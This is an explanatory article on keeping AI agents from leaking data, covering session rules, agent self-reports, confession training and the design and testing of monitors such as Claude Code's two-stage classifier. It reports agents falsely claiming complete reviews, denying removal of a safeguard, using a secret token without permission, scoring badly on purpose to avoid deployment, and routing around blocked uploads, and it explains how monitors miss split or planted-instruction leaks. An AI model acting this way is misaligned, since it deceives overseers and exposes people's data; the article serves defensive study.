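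In its main configuration, the gate blocks the whole call, so one forbidden phrase in the notes would stop the customer from joining the campaign. The gate can instead remove the phrase or ask for confirmation. It ties each confirmation to the exact call, so the agent can't change an argument after a person has approved it. Paraphrases can still get through. The gate would allow "budget customer" unless the operator had registered that phrase as derived from income, whereas a strict reader label would still apply to it.

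### Keeping three things apart

A much blunter rule is that an agent should never have access to private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out all in the same session. Microsoft calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An outsider who plants text to steal data needs all three, so removing any one stops the attack. Invariant Labs' advice to restrict an agent to one repository per session follows the same reasoning.

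The rule is attractive because an operator can apply it when connecting the tools, without labelling individual records. But useful agents often need all three. Alex's agent can't answer email without reading private mail, reading mail from other people and sending replies.

In Costa and colleagues' experiment, reading untrusted text made many tools unavailable to the ordinary agent with checks, so its results give a rough idea of how much fixed rules can reduce task completion. It completed 20% of the Slack tasks, compared with 93.3% without checks. A rule for the whole session could be even stricter, since it would also apply to calls made before the agent read any untrusted text.

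An operator could divide the work, with one session reading outside mail and another handling customer records. That helps only if the sessions are really separate. If the first saves notes that the second reads, an instruction planted in the mail can reach the second through them.

The rule also does little to prevent accidental leaks. In Microsoft's version for GitHub, the policy stops an agent from posting publicly when its context is both private and untrusted. An agent that had read only a company's private code would have a private but trusted context, so that policy alone wouldn't stop it from posting screenshots in a public repository.

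### What the user meant

The message to Nora shows why stricter labels don't settle every case. The to-do list belonged to the user, so the user may be its only permitted reader. The permitted-flow rule would then stop all twelve items, including the eight Nora could properly see. If the software treated the user's workspace as trusted, the trusted-action rule would let all twelve through.

Labelling each item separately would help, but somebody would have to decide beforehand that Nora mustn't hear about the vet, which would be wrong if she were looking after the user's dog that week. Recording the purpose helps only if it is very specific, because "status update" covers both the items Nora needed and the ones she didn't.

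Kolluri and colleagues accept this limit in their design. Prudentia can prompt a user to vouch for a document as a source of instructions, but not to give general permission to disclose its contents, because whether disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Instead, it prompts the user to approve individual calls. In Nora's case, the user would see a request to send her a message, which is what they had asked for, and would probably approve it without checking all twelve items.

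## Why not ask the agent whether it did harm?

Fixed rules either stop the whole message to Nora or let all twelve items through. Catching that kind of leak requires judging what the agent did, and the easiest way to get a judgement is to ask the agent. It has just finished the job, and its context usually still contains its tool calls. At the end of every job, the shop's software could ask the agent whether it had sent anything to someone who shouldn't have it.

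The agent's answer is a self-report, and it is useful only if four things hold:

1. The agent noticed what happened.
2. It regards what happened as harm.
3. It mentions it.
4. Its account is true.

The argument for a separate monitor is that the agent reports a leak only if all four conditions hold, and they fail for different reasons. If each condition held 90% of the time, given the ones before it, the agent would report about 66% of its leaks (0.9⁴). The 90% is a made-up figure, and some of the measured rates are much lower.

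### Noticing the harm, and counting it as harm

An agent can report only what is in its context. Some leaks happen outside that context, such as when an employee later shares the agent's note or a chat program loads an image. If the shop asks in a new session a week later, the model may have no record of the job. A separate monitor has the same problem unless the operator shows it more than the agent saw.

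Agents also hand parts of a job to other agents, called subagents. The main agent may then know only what a subagent told it. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (quoted in Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*).

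The second condition is a particular problem for accidental leaks. An agent that sends too much has usually already treated the disclosure as acceptable, and it is likely to make the same judgement if asked afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes misbehaviour in coding work mainly to overeagerness and to permissive readings of instructions, in which the model assumes it may do anything not clearly prohibited. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The user hadn't agreed to this, but a model that treats it as ordinary debugging has no reason to report it as harm.

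Asking a model directly can still improve its judgement. In Zharmagambetov and colleagues' tests, it helped GPT-4o but not two Llama models, so an operator would have to test whether it helps each model.

A more candid model does not necessarily leak less. When OpenAI replayed 50,319 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model received fewer flags for deception but more for exfiltration.

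### Mentioning it, and telling the truth

Smyth and colleagues tested the other two conditions by checking whether agents admit to unfinished work, which is a simpler matter than harm. They asked 12 models to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. The five scenarios included a security audit and a sprint-planning brief, and every set of files fitted in each model's context. Software compared each report with the model's tool calls. The standard was lenient, because an agent got credit for a file if a single line unique to that file had entered its context.

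Agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. They admitted this in only 152 of those 774 runs (19.6%). The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Runs | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a complete review | Misleading, as a share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
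| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| All twelve | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80.4% |

An agent's reports need separate tests for whether they mention a problem and whether they are true. Grok 4.6 seldom falsely claimed to have done a complete review, so it would look fairly honest in a check for false statements. But in 54 runs it didn't mention that its review was incomplete, even though the task had asked how it scoped the review. Claude Opus 5 never silently omitted the gap, but it made 36 false claims.

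The false claims also hid real faults. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but their users knew to look again.

These rates are higher than we should expect in ordinary work. The researchers made the file sets large and scattered the evidence for each defect, partly because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, which could have biased the comparison. Skipping a file is also different from leaking data. Still, the agents had an easy reporting task, because the relevant facts were in their own tool calls from the same session and the user had asked.

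Results from other settings vary widely. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined customer-service tasks that agents had failed. In most areas, the agents claimed success on 45–48% of these tasks, but in a telecom area where the simulated user could also operate the system, they did so on only 3%. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models tasks with broken tools or mismatched sources. The agents guessed results and invented files without reporting it, and changing the prompt reduced this only slightly.

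Agents can also leak data without reporting it. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, 95% of the successful attacks ended with a harmless-looking final answer, and the DeepSeek models in Dong and colleagues' sessions leaked without ever writing that they were making an exception. Nobody had asked those agents about leaks, so the results are better evidence of what agents volunteer than of how they answer questions. But a direct question doesn't guarantee a true answer. The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it* reports OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that an agent, when asked whether it had removed a safeguard, falsely said no.

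Asking a model beforehand how it would behave is no substitute. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of how they would act in described situations with their measured behaviour. For direct questions, the correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The models also understated their harmful behaviour, though most of this bias disappeared when the question was about a generic subject instead of the model itself. Because the study tested predictions rather than reports of past acts, it is only indirect evidence of what an agent will admit after a job.

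An admission can be false too. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, tests whether models confess to traits nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B confessed on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, and two Qwen models on 0–2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been partly right, since a model can invent citations without being trained to. An operator should still check an admission before telling customers that their data has leaked.

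### Training a model to confess

If models misreport because training rewards them for looking successful, developers could reward honest reports separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

The model first answers the user. A system message then prompts it to write a confession about that answer. In the confession, the model must list every instruction the answer should have followed, including implicit ones, assess whether the answer followed each one, and note any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model (a model that scores outputs during training) grades the confession only for honesty, and that grade never changes the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on the task can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn a further reward for reporting the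 cheating.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why the model shouldn't simply learn to fool the second judge as well. They don't assume that the judge is hard to fool. For a model that knows it cheated, an honest confession earns more on average whenever

```
P(judge accepts a true confession) > P(judge accepts a false denial)
```

If a false denial got past the judge half the time, the model would still do better by confessing as long as the judge accepted true confessions more than half the time. That is plausible because the model can show exactly how it cheated. Verifying one admitted fault is also easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

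OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge often accepted these false counts. As training continued, the judge got worse at assessing the letters, but the model's confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak judge graded them. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the rule.

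Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average rate of unconfessed violations was 4.4%. OpenAI describes this as the chance that the model both breaks an instruction and fails to confess. On that reading, it is a share of all cases, not a false negative rate, which would be the share of violations that the model hid. The model would have hidden 8.8% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

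The remaining failures matter more for leaks than OpenAI's account suggests. Almost all of them occurred because the model was confused by ambiguous instructions or hadn't detected its own mistake. OpenAI calls such errors typically benign because they involve no attempt to mislead. But many accidental leaks come from this kind of confusion, and the lack of bad intent didn't protect the customer whose card disputes went to the courier. Rewarding confessions can't help here, because the model hasn't detected the mistake it would need to confess.

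Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say that it had failed an objective, while the earlier version was more often unsure. Results appeared to get worse on one test, where the model had a reason to score badly on purpose because it had read that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. An operator investigating a leak could get a similarly incomplete confession, in which the agent lists what it sent but doesn't explain why.

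Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer only the questions people think to ask. If the shop's form has questions only about passwords and medical records, an agent could complete it honestly without mentioning card disputes. The confession's list of implicit instructions might cover card disputes, but only if the model infers the shop's unwritten rule about them.

OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says it used relatively little computation and data. Other researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also admitted to hidden objectives, according to *Split Personality Training* (2026). That paper's own method puts an honest "persona" in a small set of extra weights. The developer switches these weights off while the model does its normal work, so training the persona can't make the model worse at its job.

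Honesty training doesn't always carry over to new tasks. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, made false claims about its own actions. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work but still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent's final message is honest just because the developer trained for honesty. The result doesn't show that confessions fail, because the benchmark used the ordinary commercial agents and didn't request OpenAI's kind of confession.

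### What system cards measure

Developers now run their own tests of whether agents report their work accurately. In its card for Astra, OpenAI counts misleading statements in the final response to coding tasks, such as false reports of completed actions or checks. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made them four times as often as Astra. A second test gave the model a task that would normally need a search, but with the search tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. On slightly updated versions of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was nearly 8 times that of GPT-6 Sol on the first and nearly 16 times on the second.

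This is real progress, but the shop can't tell from it how often its own agent will misreport. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and doesn't expect the same rates in normal use. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage dishonesty.

The card also includes a result from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In response to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated its false claims or didn't correct them. Apollo warns against drawing much comfort from the low rate, because it had only three days for testing and Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested.

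Anthropic's cards measure how often its models falsely claim to have completed work. According to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's blog, the card for Claude Fable 5 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed that its review was complete in 39 of Smyth and colleagues' 100 runs. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that a model's honesty in one kind of work is a poor predictor of its honesty in another.

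### What a self-report is worth

One advantage of a self-report is that it takes only one more message to a model that already has the job in its context, whereas a person would have to read the whole log. Another is that the model can give a reason for what it did. The shop's log would show that the agent sent the card disputes to the courier, but not that the model had, say, mistaken the internal note for a delivery instruction. Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may have an advantage over an outside observer because it can draw on its internal processing from the original task, including parts it never wrote down. They haven't yet measured how much this helps.

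The agent's reason might be wrong, but staff can test it, for example by removing the note from the order record and running the job again. If the agent admits to a leak and names the file and recipient, staff also know where to look in the log and can check the admission in minutes. The coding assistant in the NordLayer case recommended replacing the secrets it had exposed, which was the right first step.

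A calculation shows how much the agent's answer should change an operator's mind. Suppose an agent does 10,000 jobs and leaks data in 100 of them. It admits 20% of its leaks, close to the rate at which Smyth and colleagues' agents admitted gaps, and falsely confesses to a leak in 1% of the harmless jobs.

| Agent's answer | Jobs | Jobs with a leak | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I leaked something" | 119 | 20 | 17% |
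| "No" | 9,881 | 80 | 0.8% |

Before asking the agent, the operator would put the chance of a leak at 1%. A yes raises that to 17%, which easily justifies opening the log. A no lowers it only to 0.8%, so the operator shouldn't close an investigation or exempt a job from other checks on that basis.

Better training could change this. If the agent admitted 90% of its leaks, a "no" would lower the chance that it had leaked data to about 0.1%. The dispute over self-reports is largely about whether training can get close to that rate for leaks the agent didn't recognise as leaks. OpenAI's results give little reason to expect that it can.

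For now, a self-report works best alongside a log of what data left and where it went, and an independent judgement of whether that data should have left. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) found that trained self-reports and a separate monitor missed different cases, and that using both gave the most robust results.

A judgement of harm isn't independent if it relies on the agent's own account. Advani asked five language models to pick out false claims of success in the customer-service tasks. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because they relied on how confident the agent's closing words sounded instead of checking what had changed in the system.

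## How is a monitor that reports to people built?

An operator who doesn't want to depend on the agent's own report of its actions needs a separate program to judge them. Its designers must decide what the monitor reads, how much of a job it judges at once, whether it acts before or after the agent does, and what happens when it flags possible harm. These decisions largely determine which leaks it can catch.

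### What the monitor reads

The agent's final answer is the cheapest thing to check because it is short, but leaks seldom show up in it.

Tool calls are much better because they contain the data the agent tried to send, and usually the recipient. A monitor that read the shop's `send_email` call would see the card disputes in the body and the courier's address as the recipient. The call wouldn't show where the data came from, which can determine whether sending it was a leak, as it did for the income bracket in the garden furniture campaign.

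Letting the monitor read tool results would fill that gap, since the customer's record reaches the agent as the result of a call. But tool results also contain whatever outsiders have written, so if the monitor is itself a language model, the planted line that misled the agent may mislead the monitor too. Tool results are also long and full of private data, and a monitor that stores them creates a second copy for the operator to protect.

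A monitor can also read records made by other software. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes detectors that look for signs of data exfiltration in the agent's own runtime logs and in the audit logs of databases and access systems. These records can help confirm what happened, whatever the agent wrote about it. They are weaker evidence of whether it should have happened, because a mail server may log a proper email to the courier the same way as one that contains card disputes.

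The monitor can read only what the agent's software records. Claude Code can send a stream of events to an operator's security system. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the default events include the length of a user's prompt but not its text, and leave out the arguments of tool calls. A monitor with only those events couldn't compare the data sent with the request. The operator can add the prompt text and the arguments, but Claude Code then cuts off any argument value after 512 characters. If the card disputes came late in a long email, the monitor would not receive them. A fuller setting records each tool's input and output, up to a default limit of 60 KB, and can include the raw contents of files.

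### One action or a whole session

A monitor that checks one action at a time can be fast, and when it flags a call, staff know exactly which one to look at. Amazon's service for running agents, for example, can check the inputs of every tool call made through its gateway, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). But several calls that each look harmless can together leak data, as when a planted instruction tells an agent to send a secret in four pieces.

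A monitor that reads the whole session can detect a leak split across several actions. It has more text to read, so each judgement takes longer and costs more. If it waits until the session ends, all the data may already have left. Agent software also often shortens old parts of a long conversation to make room. Anthropic warns that if a user tells Claude Code "don't push", this shortening can remove the message, and the classifier that reviews the agent's actions then has no record of the restriction. A session monitor therefore needs its own complete log, separate from the agent's context.

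Some products compare an agent's current behavior with its past behavior. Aurva's *Intent Drift* looks for new destinations and for changes in the amount or pattern of familiar activity, such as a sudden rise in the agent's use of a known service. Lasso Security's *Introducing Intent Security* describes a similar comparison, with a baseline for each user, agent and application. This can reveal a leak that nobody had written a rule for. But if the shop's agent had pasted whole records into its emails to couriers since its first day, the baseline would include the leak, and the monitor might not report it.

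### Before or after the action

A check before the tool runs can prevent the leak, but it has to be fast because the user's job is waiting, and it can't use the action's results because they don't exist yet. In Claude Code's Code Mode, the agent writes a program that may contain several tool calls. The classifier reviews the whole program once before it runs, not each call separately. If the program fetches a customer's record and emails it, the classifier has access to the instructions but not the record.

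A check that runs after the agent acts can use everything that happened, including whether the email went out. It can also use a slower, more careful model, and a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time without interrupting anyone's work. Its weakness is that the courier already has the data by then. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews sessions after they end and sends suspicious cases to people.

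The two designs also fail differently when the monitor breaks. A gate can refuse any action it hasn't reviewed, as Claude Code does when Anthropic's servers were supposed to check an action but returned no verdict. If a monitor that reviews sessions afterwards crashes, no alert arrives, and staff can't distinguish this from a day without leaks. It should therefore report the sessions it failed to review as well as the ones it flagged as suspicious.

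### What to do about a suspicion

Blocking a call stops the data from leaving, but the agent may then finish the job another way, so the operator never looks at what it first attempted. The agent can also be unaware that a data loss prevention (DLP) rule blocked it, as Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* notes of the company's Agent 365 agents. The document advises operators to send alerts to the agent's owner, who can then work out how the blocks affect the agent's work.

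With masking, which is less disruptive, the monitor could remove the line about disputes and let the rest of the email go to the courier, so the parcel still gets traced. The monitor must identify the exact words that shouldn't leave, which is fairly easy for a card number but much harder for a paraphrase.

The monitor could also ask the user, who knows best what the request meant. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic thinks many people approve them by reflex. Even a careful employee may not know the shop's rules on payment data, and the customer whose data is at stake isn't there to object.

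Alerting the operator informs people who should know the rules and can correct the cause, for example by changing what `get_order` returns. But an alert doesn't stop anything by itself, and each one takes staff time. A monitor can use more than one response, and several commercial products let the operator set a different response for each policy.

### The two-stage check in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode is a useful example because Anthropic has published its design in detail, including some alternatives it rejected. The company released it in March 2026 for people who were tired of approving prompts or had turned them off altogether. When the agent proposes an action, the software works through these steps:

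1. It applies the allow, ask and deny rules. It suspends very broad allow rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without further review, with a few exceptions.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. The classifier first gives a one-word decision, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking".
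4. If that decision is to block, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. If the first decision is to allow, the action runs.
5. If the second decision is also to block, the agent gets a refusal in place of the tool's result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to evade the restriction.

The monitor works in two stages because reasoning carefully about every command would be slow and take too much computation. The first stage makes one-word decisions, which take little computation but flag too many harmless actions. The second stage reasons only about the flagged actions. Its prompt differs from the first stage's only in the final instruction, so the software can reuse most of the earlier computation. The second stage clears most of the false alarms but also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. It can't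 catch dangerous actions that the first stage allowed, because it never reviews them.

Anthropic wants the classifier to "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said," so it reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. An agent trying to finish a job can write that the user implicitly approved a step, or that a file is definitely its own, and those claims might mislead a classifier that read them.

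The software also removes tool results from the classifier's input, so that text planted in them can't influence the classifier directly. Suppose a file contains a planted instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for validation, and the agent obeys. The classifier receives only the user's request and the agent's command to send the passwords, and it can block the command whatever prompted it. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent.

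Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions, perhaps because the longer record is harder to read and contains more of the agent's own framing. When it read only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had clearly requested, because it couldn't see the user messages that showed what the agent had permission to do.

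If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, a classifier that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. It also can't check the source of a customer's income bracket, which is s in Dong and colleagues' test. Anthropic's current documentation describes a partial remedy in Claude Code. The operator's own code can attach a note to a tool result, and the classifier treats the note as information from the application. For example, the shop's software could state that a record came from a support case without showing the classifier any text that a customer had written.

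Subagents need extra checks. When the main agent gives a subagent a task, that instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the main agent invents looks as if the user authorised it. The classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work in case something it read hijacked it, and adds a warning to the report if it finds a problem.

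### Why auto mode is chiefly a gate

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. One blocked command may be a misunderstanding, but an agent that keeps trying needs a person's attention. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action.

This depends on somebody being there. In the March design, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, unless the operator has set up another way to answer prompts. The change is sensible for a long overnight job that shouldn't fail over three refused commands, but it also means an agent could attempt a leak many times before morning without anyone hearing about it.

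Auto mode is therefore mainly a gate, and it reports mostly to the agent and the user. The user is notified of an ordinary block and can find it in a list of recent ones, but the operator's security staff get no alert unless they have set one up. Anthropic explains that they can have Claude Code run their own code at each denial, and that this code receives the exact input of the blocked call. They can also collect the event stream, but Claude Code sends only raw events, and Anthropic leaves anomaly detection and alerting to the operator's own system.

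### Changes since August 2026

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless someone had chosen another mode. Later versions made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for the American health-records law.

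The two-stage design affects many more people as a result, and Anthropic has changed several parts of it. Claude Sonnet 5 has replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the usual classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now check actions as part of the agent's own model requests, so Claude Code doesn't send separate requests for the checks. The classifier also gets more information about destinations. For example, before the agent sends code to a repository, the classifier gets information on whether that repository is public, private or trusted.

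The rules now have an explicit order. Hard-deny rules, which include the built-in rule against data exfiltration, always block. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This might help with harmful instructions that a user pastes in, like the one in Anthropic's test with cloud credentials, because the user's apparent consent doesn't override the rule. Soft-deny rules also block, but an allow rule or a user's request for the exact action can override them. For example, an instruction to force-push a branch authorises the agent to overwrite that branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

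One of the current default rules blocks sensitive details in anything the agent sends to other people, unless the user's own message authorised those details for that recipient. If the shop's agent ran in auto mode, the classifier would read the employee's question about order 4417, then the agent's email mentioning card disputes. It could block that email without having read the customer's record.

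The protection has gaps. Another default lets data go to services the operator has listed as trusted, so if the shop listed the courier's domain to avoid needless blocks, the classifier might let the disputes through. The NordLayer leak would probably get past too, because it happened when the assistant read a file, and ordinary file reads inside the project don't go to the classifier.

Anthropic describes a leak that auto mode prevented inside the company. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do next. The workaround resembles the one behind the leaked screenshots, and its destination made it easy to recognise.

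### Monitors that compare a session with its purpose

Some newer DLP products report to security staff more directly. Bedrock Data, a security company (not Amazon's Bedrock service), sells one called Agent DLP. According to Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP*, the product infers the business purpose behind a user's request and compares the agent's behaviour with that purpose and the organisation's policy. It evaluates each action in light of earlier ones, then reviews the whole session. Depending on the policy, it alerts the security team, masks the data or blocks the action.

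In the shop, such a monitor might infer that the employee wanted to find a parcel. Looking up the order and emailing the courier its number and address would fit that purpose, but including the sentence about card disputes would not. If the shop had set the policy to alert, the email would still go out, and the security team would receive a report.

Reviewing the session also lets the product catch data that is sensitive only in combination. A name, a date of birth and a diagnosis may each be harmless in separate calls but together reveal a patient's illness. The product can mask one of the three so that the full set never appears. IT Brief New Zealand describes another example, in which the product immediately blocks a support agent's customer lookup because the result contains an address, a card number and a social security number. The product can also allow a marketing agent's query for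 email addresses and only record it. This observe-only setting lets an operator see what a policy would catch before it starts to interrupt people's work.

These descriptions come from the vendor or from reports of its announcements, so they cover what the product is supposed to do, not how well it judges purpose. Judging purpose is difficult. Forrester, a research firm, divides intent into five layers, including what the agent's maker designed it to do, why the company deployed it, and what a person in a given role may request, and these layers can conflict. An employee running the garden furniture campaign might welcome a note about a customer's income because it would help sell the furniture, but the shop's policy forbids it. A monitor that checked only whether an action served the user's purpose would allow the note.

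When the purpose is as vague as Nora's status update, the monitor has to guess, as the agent did. But if the monitor only sends alerts, a wrong guess doesn't delay the message.

Microsoft has a simpler monitor whose main output is also an alert. *Insider risk management for risky agents* describes a policy that applies automatically to agents built on two Microsoft platforms and raises an alert when an agent's activity exceeds set thresholds. Thresholds are easy to explain and work well for detecting a sudden bulk download, but a single email with one customer's card disputes would be unlikely to exceed one. The operator has to add some other agents to a policy by name. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* warns that without this coverage, an agent that sends data out generates no risk signal.

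### What a useful alert contains

A notice from auto mode names the tool and the rule that the classifier matched, such as "Data Exfiltration", and in most sessions it has no written explanation. That may be enough for a user who has just watched the agent work, but security staff who open an alert the next morning didn't see what happened. They need to know at least the action, the data, the recipient, the rule at issue, the evidence and the severity.

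Here is an alert for the email to the courier, with invented times and reference numbers.

| Part of the alert | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | The support agent called `send_email` at 10:42 on 3 November. The mail server accepted the message at 10:42, so the data has left. |
| Data | An internal note about two disputed card payments, concerning one customer (order 4417). |
| Recipient | The courier's enquiries address, outside the company. The courier may receive the order number and delivery address. |
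| Rule at issue | A message to an outside company may contain only what the request needs. The shop has no specific rule on card disputes. |
| Evidence | The employee asked the agent to find out where the order was. The third sentence of the email reads "Customer has disputed [masked]". Full session: reference 88213. |
| Severity | 4 out of 10. The shop can't reliably recall the email, but it concerns one customer and went to a known company. Confidence: high. |

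The first row has to show whether the action ran. A blocked attempt and a completed leak may involve identical tool calls, but only the leak exposes the customer's data. Claude Code's event stream can supply this information because it records executed and rejected calls under different event names.

The data row describes the information without repeating all of it. An alert may pass through email, chat and a ticketing system, so quoting the customer's full record would spread the data the monitor is meant to protect. Anthropic similarly warns that tool arguments in its event stream can contain sensitive values, and advises operators to filter or remove them. But a reviewer has to be able to check whether the monitor was right, so the original should remain in a log that only a few people can open.

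The rule row is hard to fill in when no specific rule exists. Bedrock Data's chief executive told Help Net Security that in early deployments the riskiest activity often matched no existing policy. That is a vendor's impression, but it fits the shop, where nobody had thought to mention card disputes. The alert can still include a general principle and a note that no narrower rule exists. The staff can then write one, which is harder to do after an alert that reads only "suspicious email".

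An alert should give the reviewer enough evidence to disagree with the monitor. In this alert, the employee's request and the sentence from the email are facts in the log, while the claim that the courier didn't need that sentence is the monitor's judgement. Mixing the two would make the judgement look more certain than it is. The reviewer also needs the link to the session, because the employee might have authorised the disclosure in an earlier message. Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, gives every event that follows from one user prompt the same identifier, so an investigator can reconstruct everything the agent did in response.

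Staff need a severity scale that they apply consistently. Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10 in a review of flagged sessions. A 0 was a fully reversible action in the local workspace, a 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 was irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The 4 in the shop's alert is a rough placement on that scale, and the same email with 5,000 customers' records would rate much higher. Confidence is separate from severity, because a monitor can be sure of a small leak or unsure of a very large one, and Aurva's findings include both cases.

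Anthropic's review also scored how explicitly the user had asked for each action. An operator could add this score to an alert to help distinguish an employee's bad instruction from an agent's own initiative. The two can be easy to confuse in logs. Forcepoint, another DLP vendor, records the agent's identity and the user who triggered it for every action. Claude Code doesn't act under an account of its own, so its events carry the identity of the developer who started the session. In the shop, an alert built from similar records might name the employee as the sender of the card disputes, although the employee only asked about a parcel.

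## How is such a monitor tested, and how often is it wrong?

Developers test a monitor by running it on a set of actions that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. They then count the harmful actions it missed and the harmless ones it flagged. The error rates depend heavily on where the actions came from and who labelled them.

### Where the test cases come from

Anthropic tested auto mode, its two-stage check for Claude Code, on three sets of actions and published the results in March 2026. The largest set contained 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees' sessions. Real traffic is the best source for a false positive rate because it includes the routine commands that make up most of what a monitor checks. It works poorly for measuring false negatives because it may contain very few harmful calls. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, this set contains about one, and someone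 has to identify it. The traffic also has to resemble the operator's own, so a false positive rate from programmers at an AI company may not apply to the shop's support agent, which mostly looks up orders and writes emails.

Another set had 52 overeager actions from real sessions. An employee had refused each one, or a later review had flagged it. The set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous while the company is recording, and somebody has to notice. The email about card disputes might never have entered such a set, because the employee saw only "I've asked the courier".

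The remaining 1,000 cases were synthetic data leaks, many of them disguised. They included web requests containing sensitive data, code sent to untrusted repositories and passwords in web addresses. A developer can generate as many synthetic leaks as it likes, so sample size is not a problem. But the results apply only to leaks like the ones the developer thought of, and none of Anthropic's published examples is an otherwise proper email to the right company with one sentence that should have been left out.

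A developer can also replay an incident by giving the monitor the recorded actions and checking whether, and how early, it raises an alert. OpenAI has built tests from its own incidents and reports that models which improved on them also behaved more safely in deployment. It argues that a test should match the mix and length of real jobs. A replay is good evidence that the monitor would catch the same incident again, but one incident can't provide an error rate, and the developers usually know about the incident before they build the monitor. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that when the company replayed its July 2026 incident, its newer monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours before the original breach, though nobody has published an independent check.

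### Who decides what counts as harm

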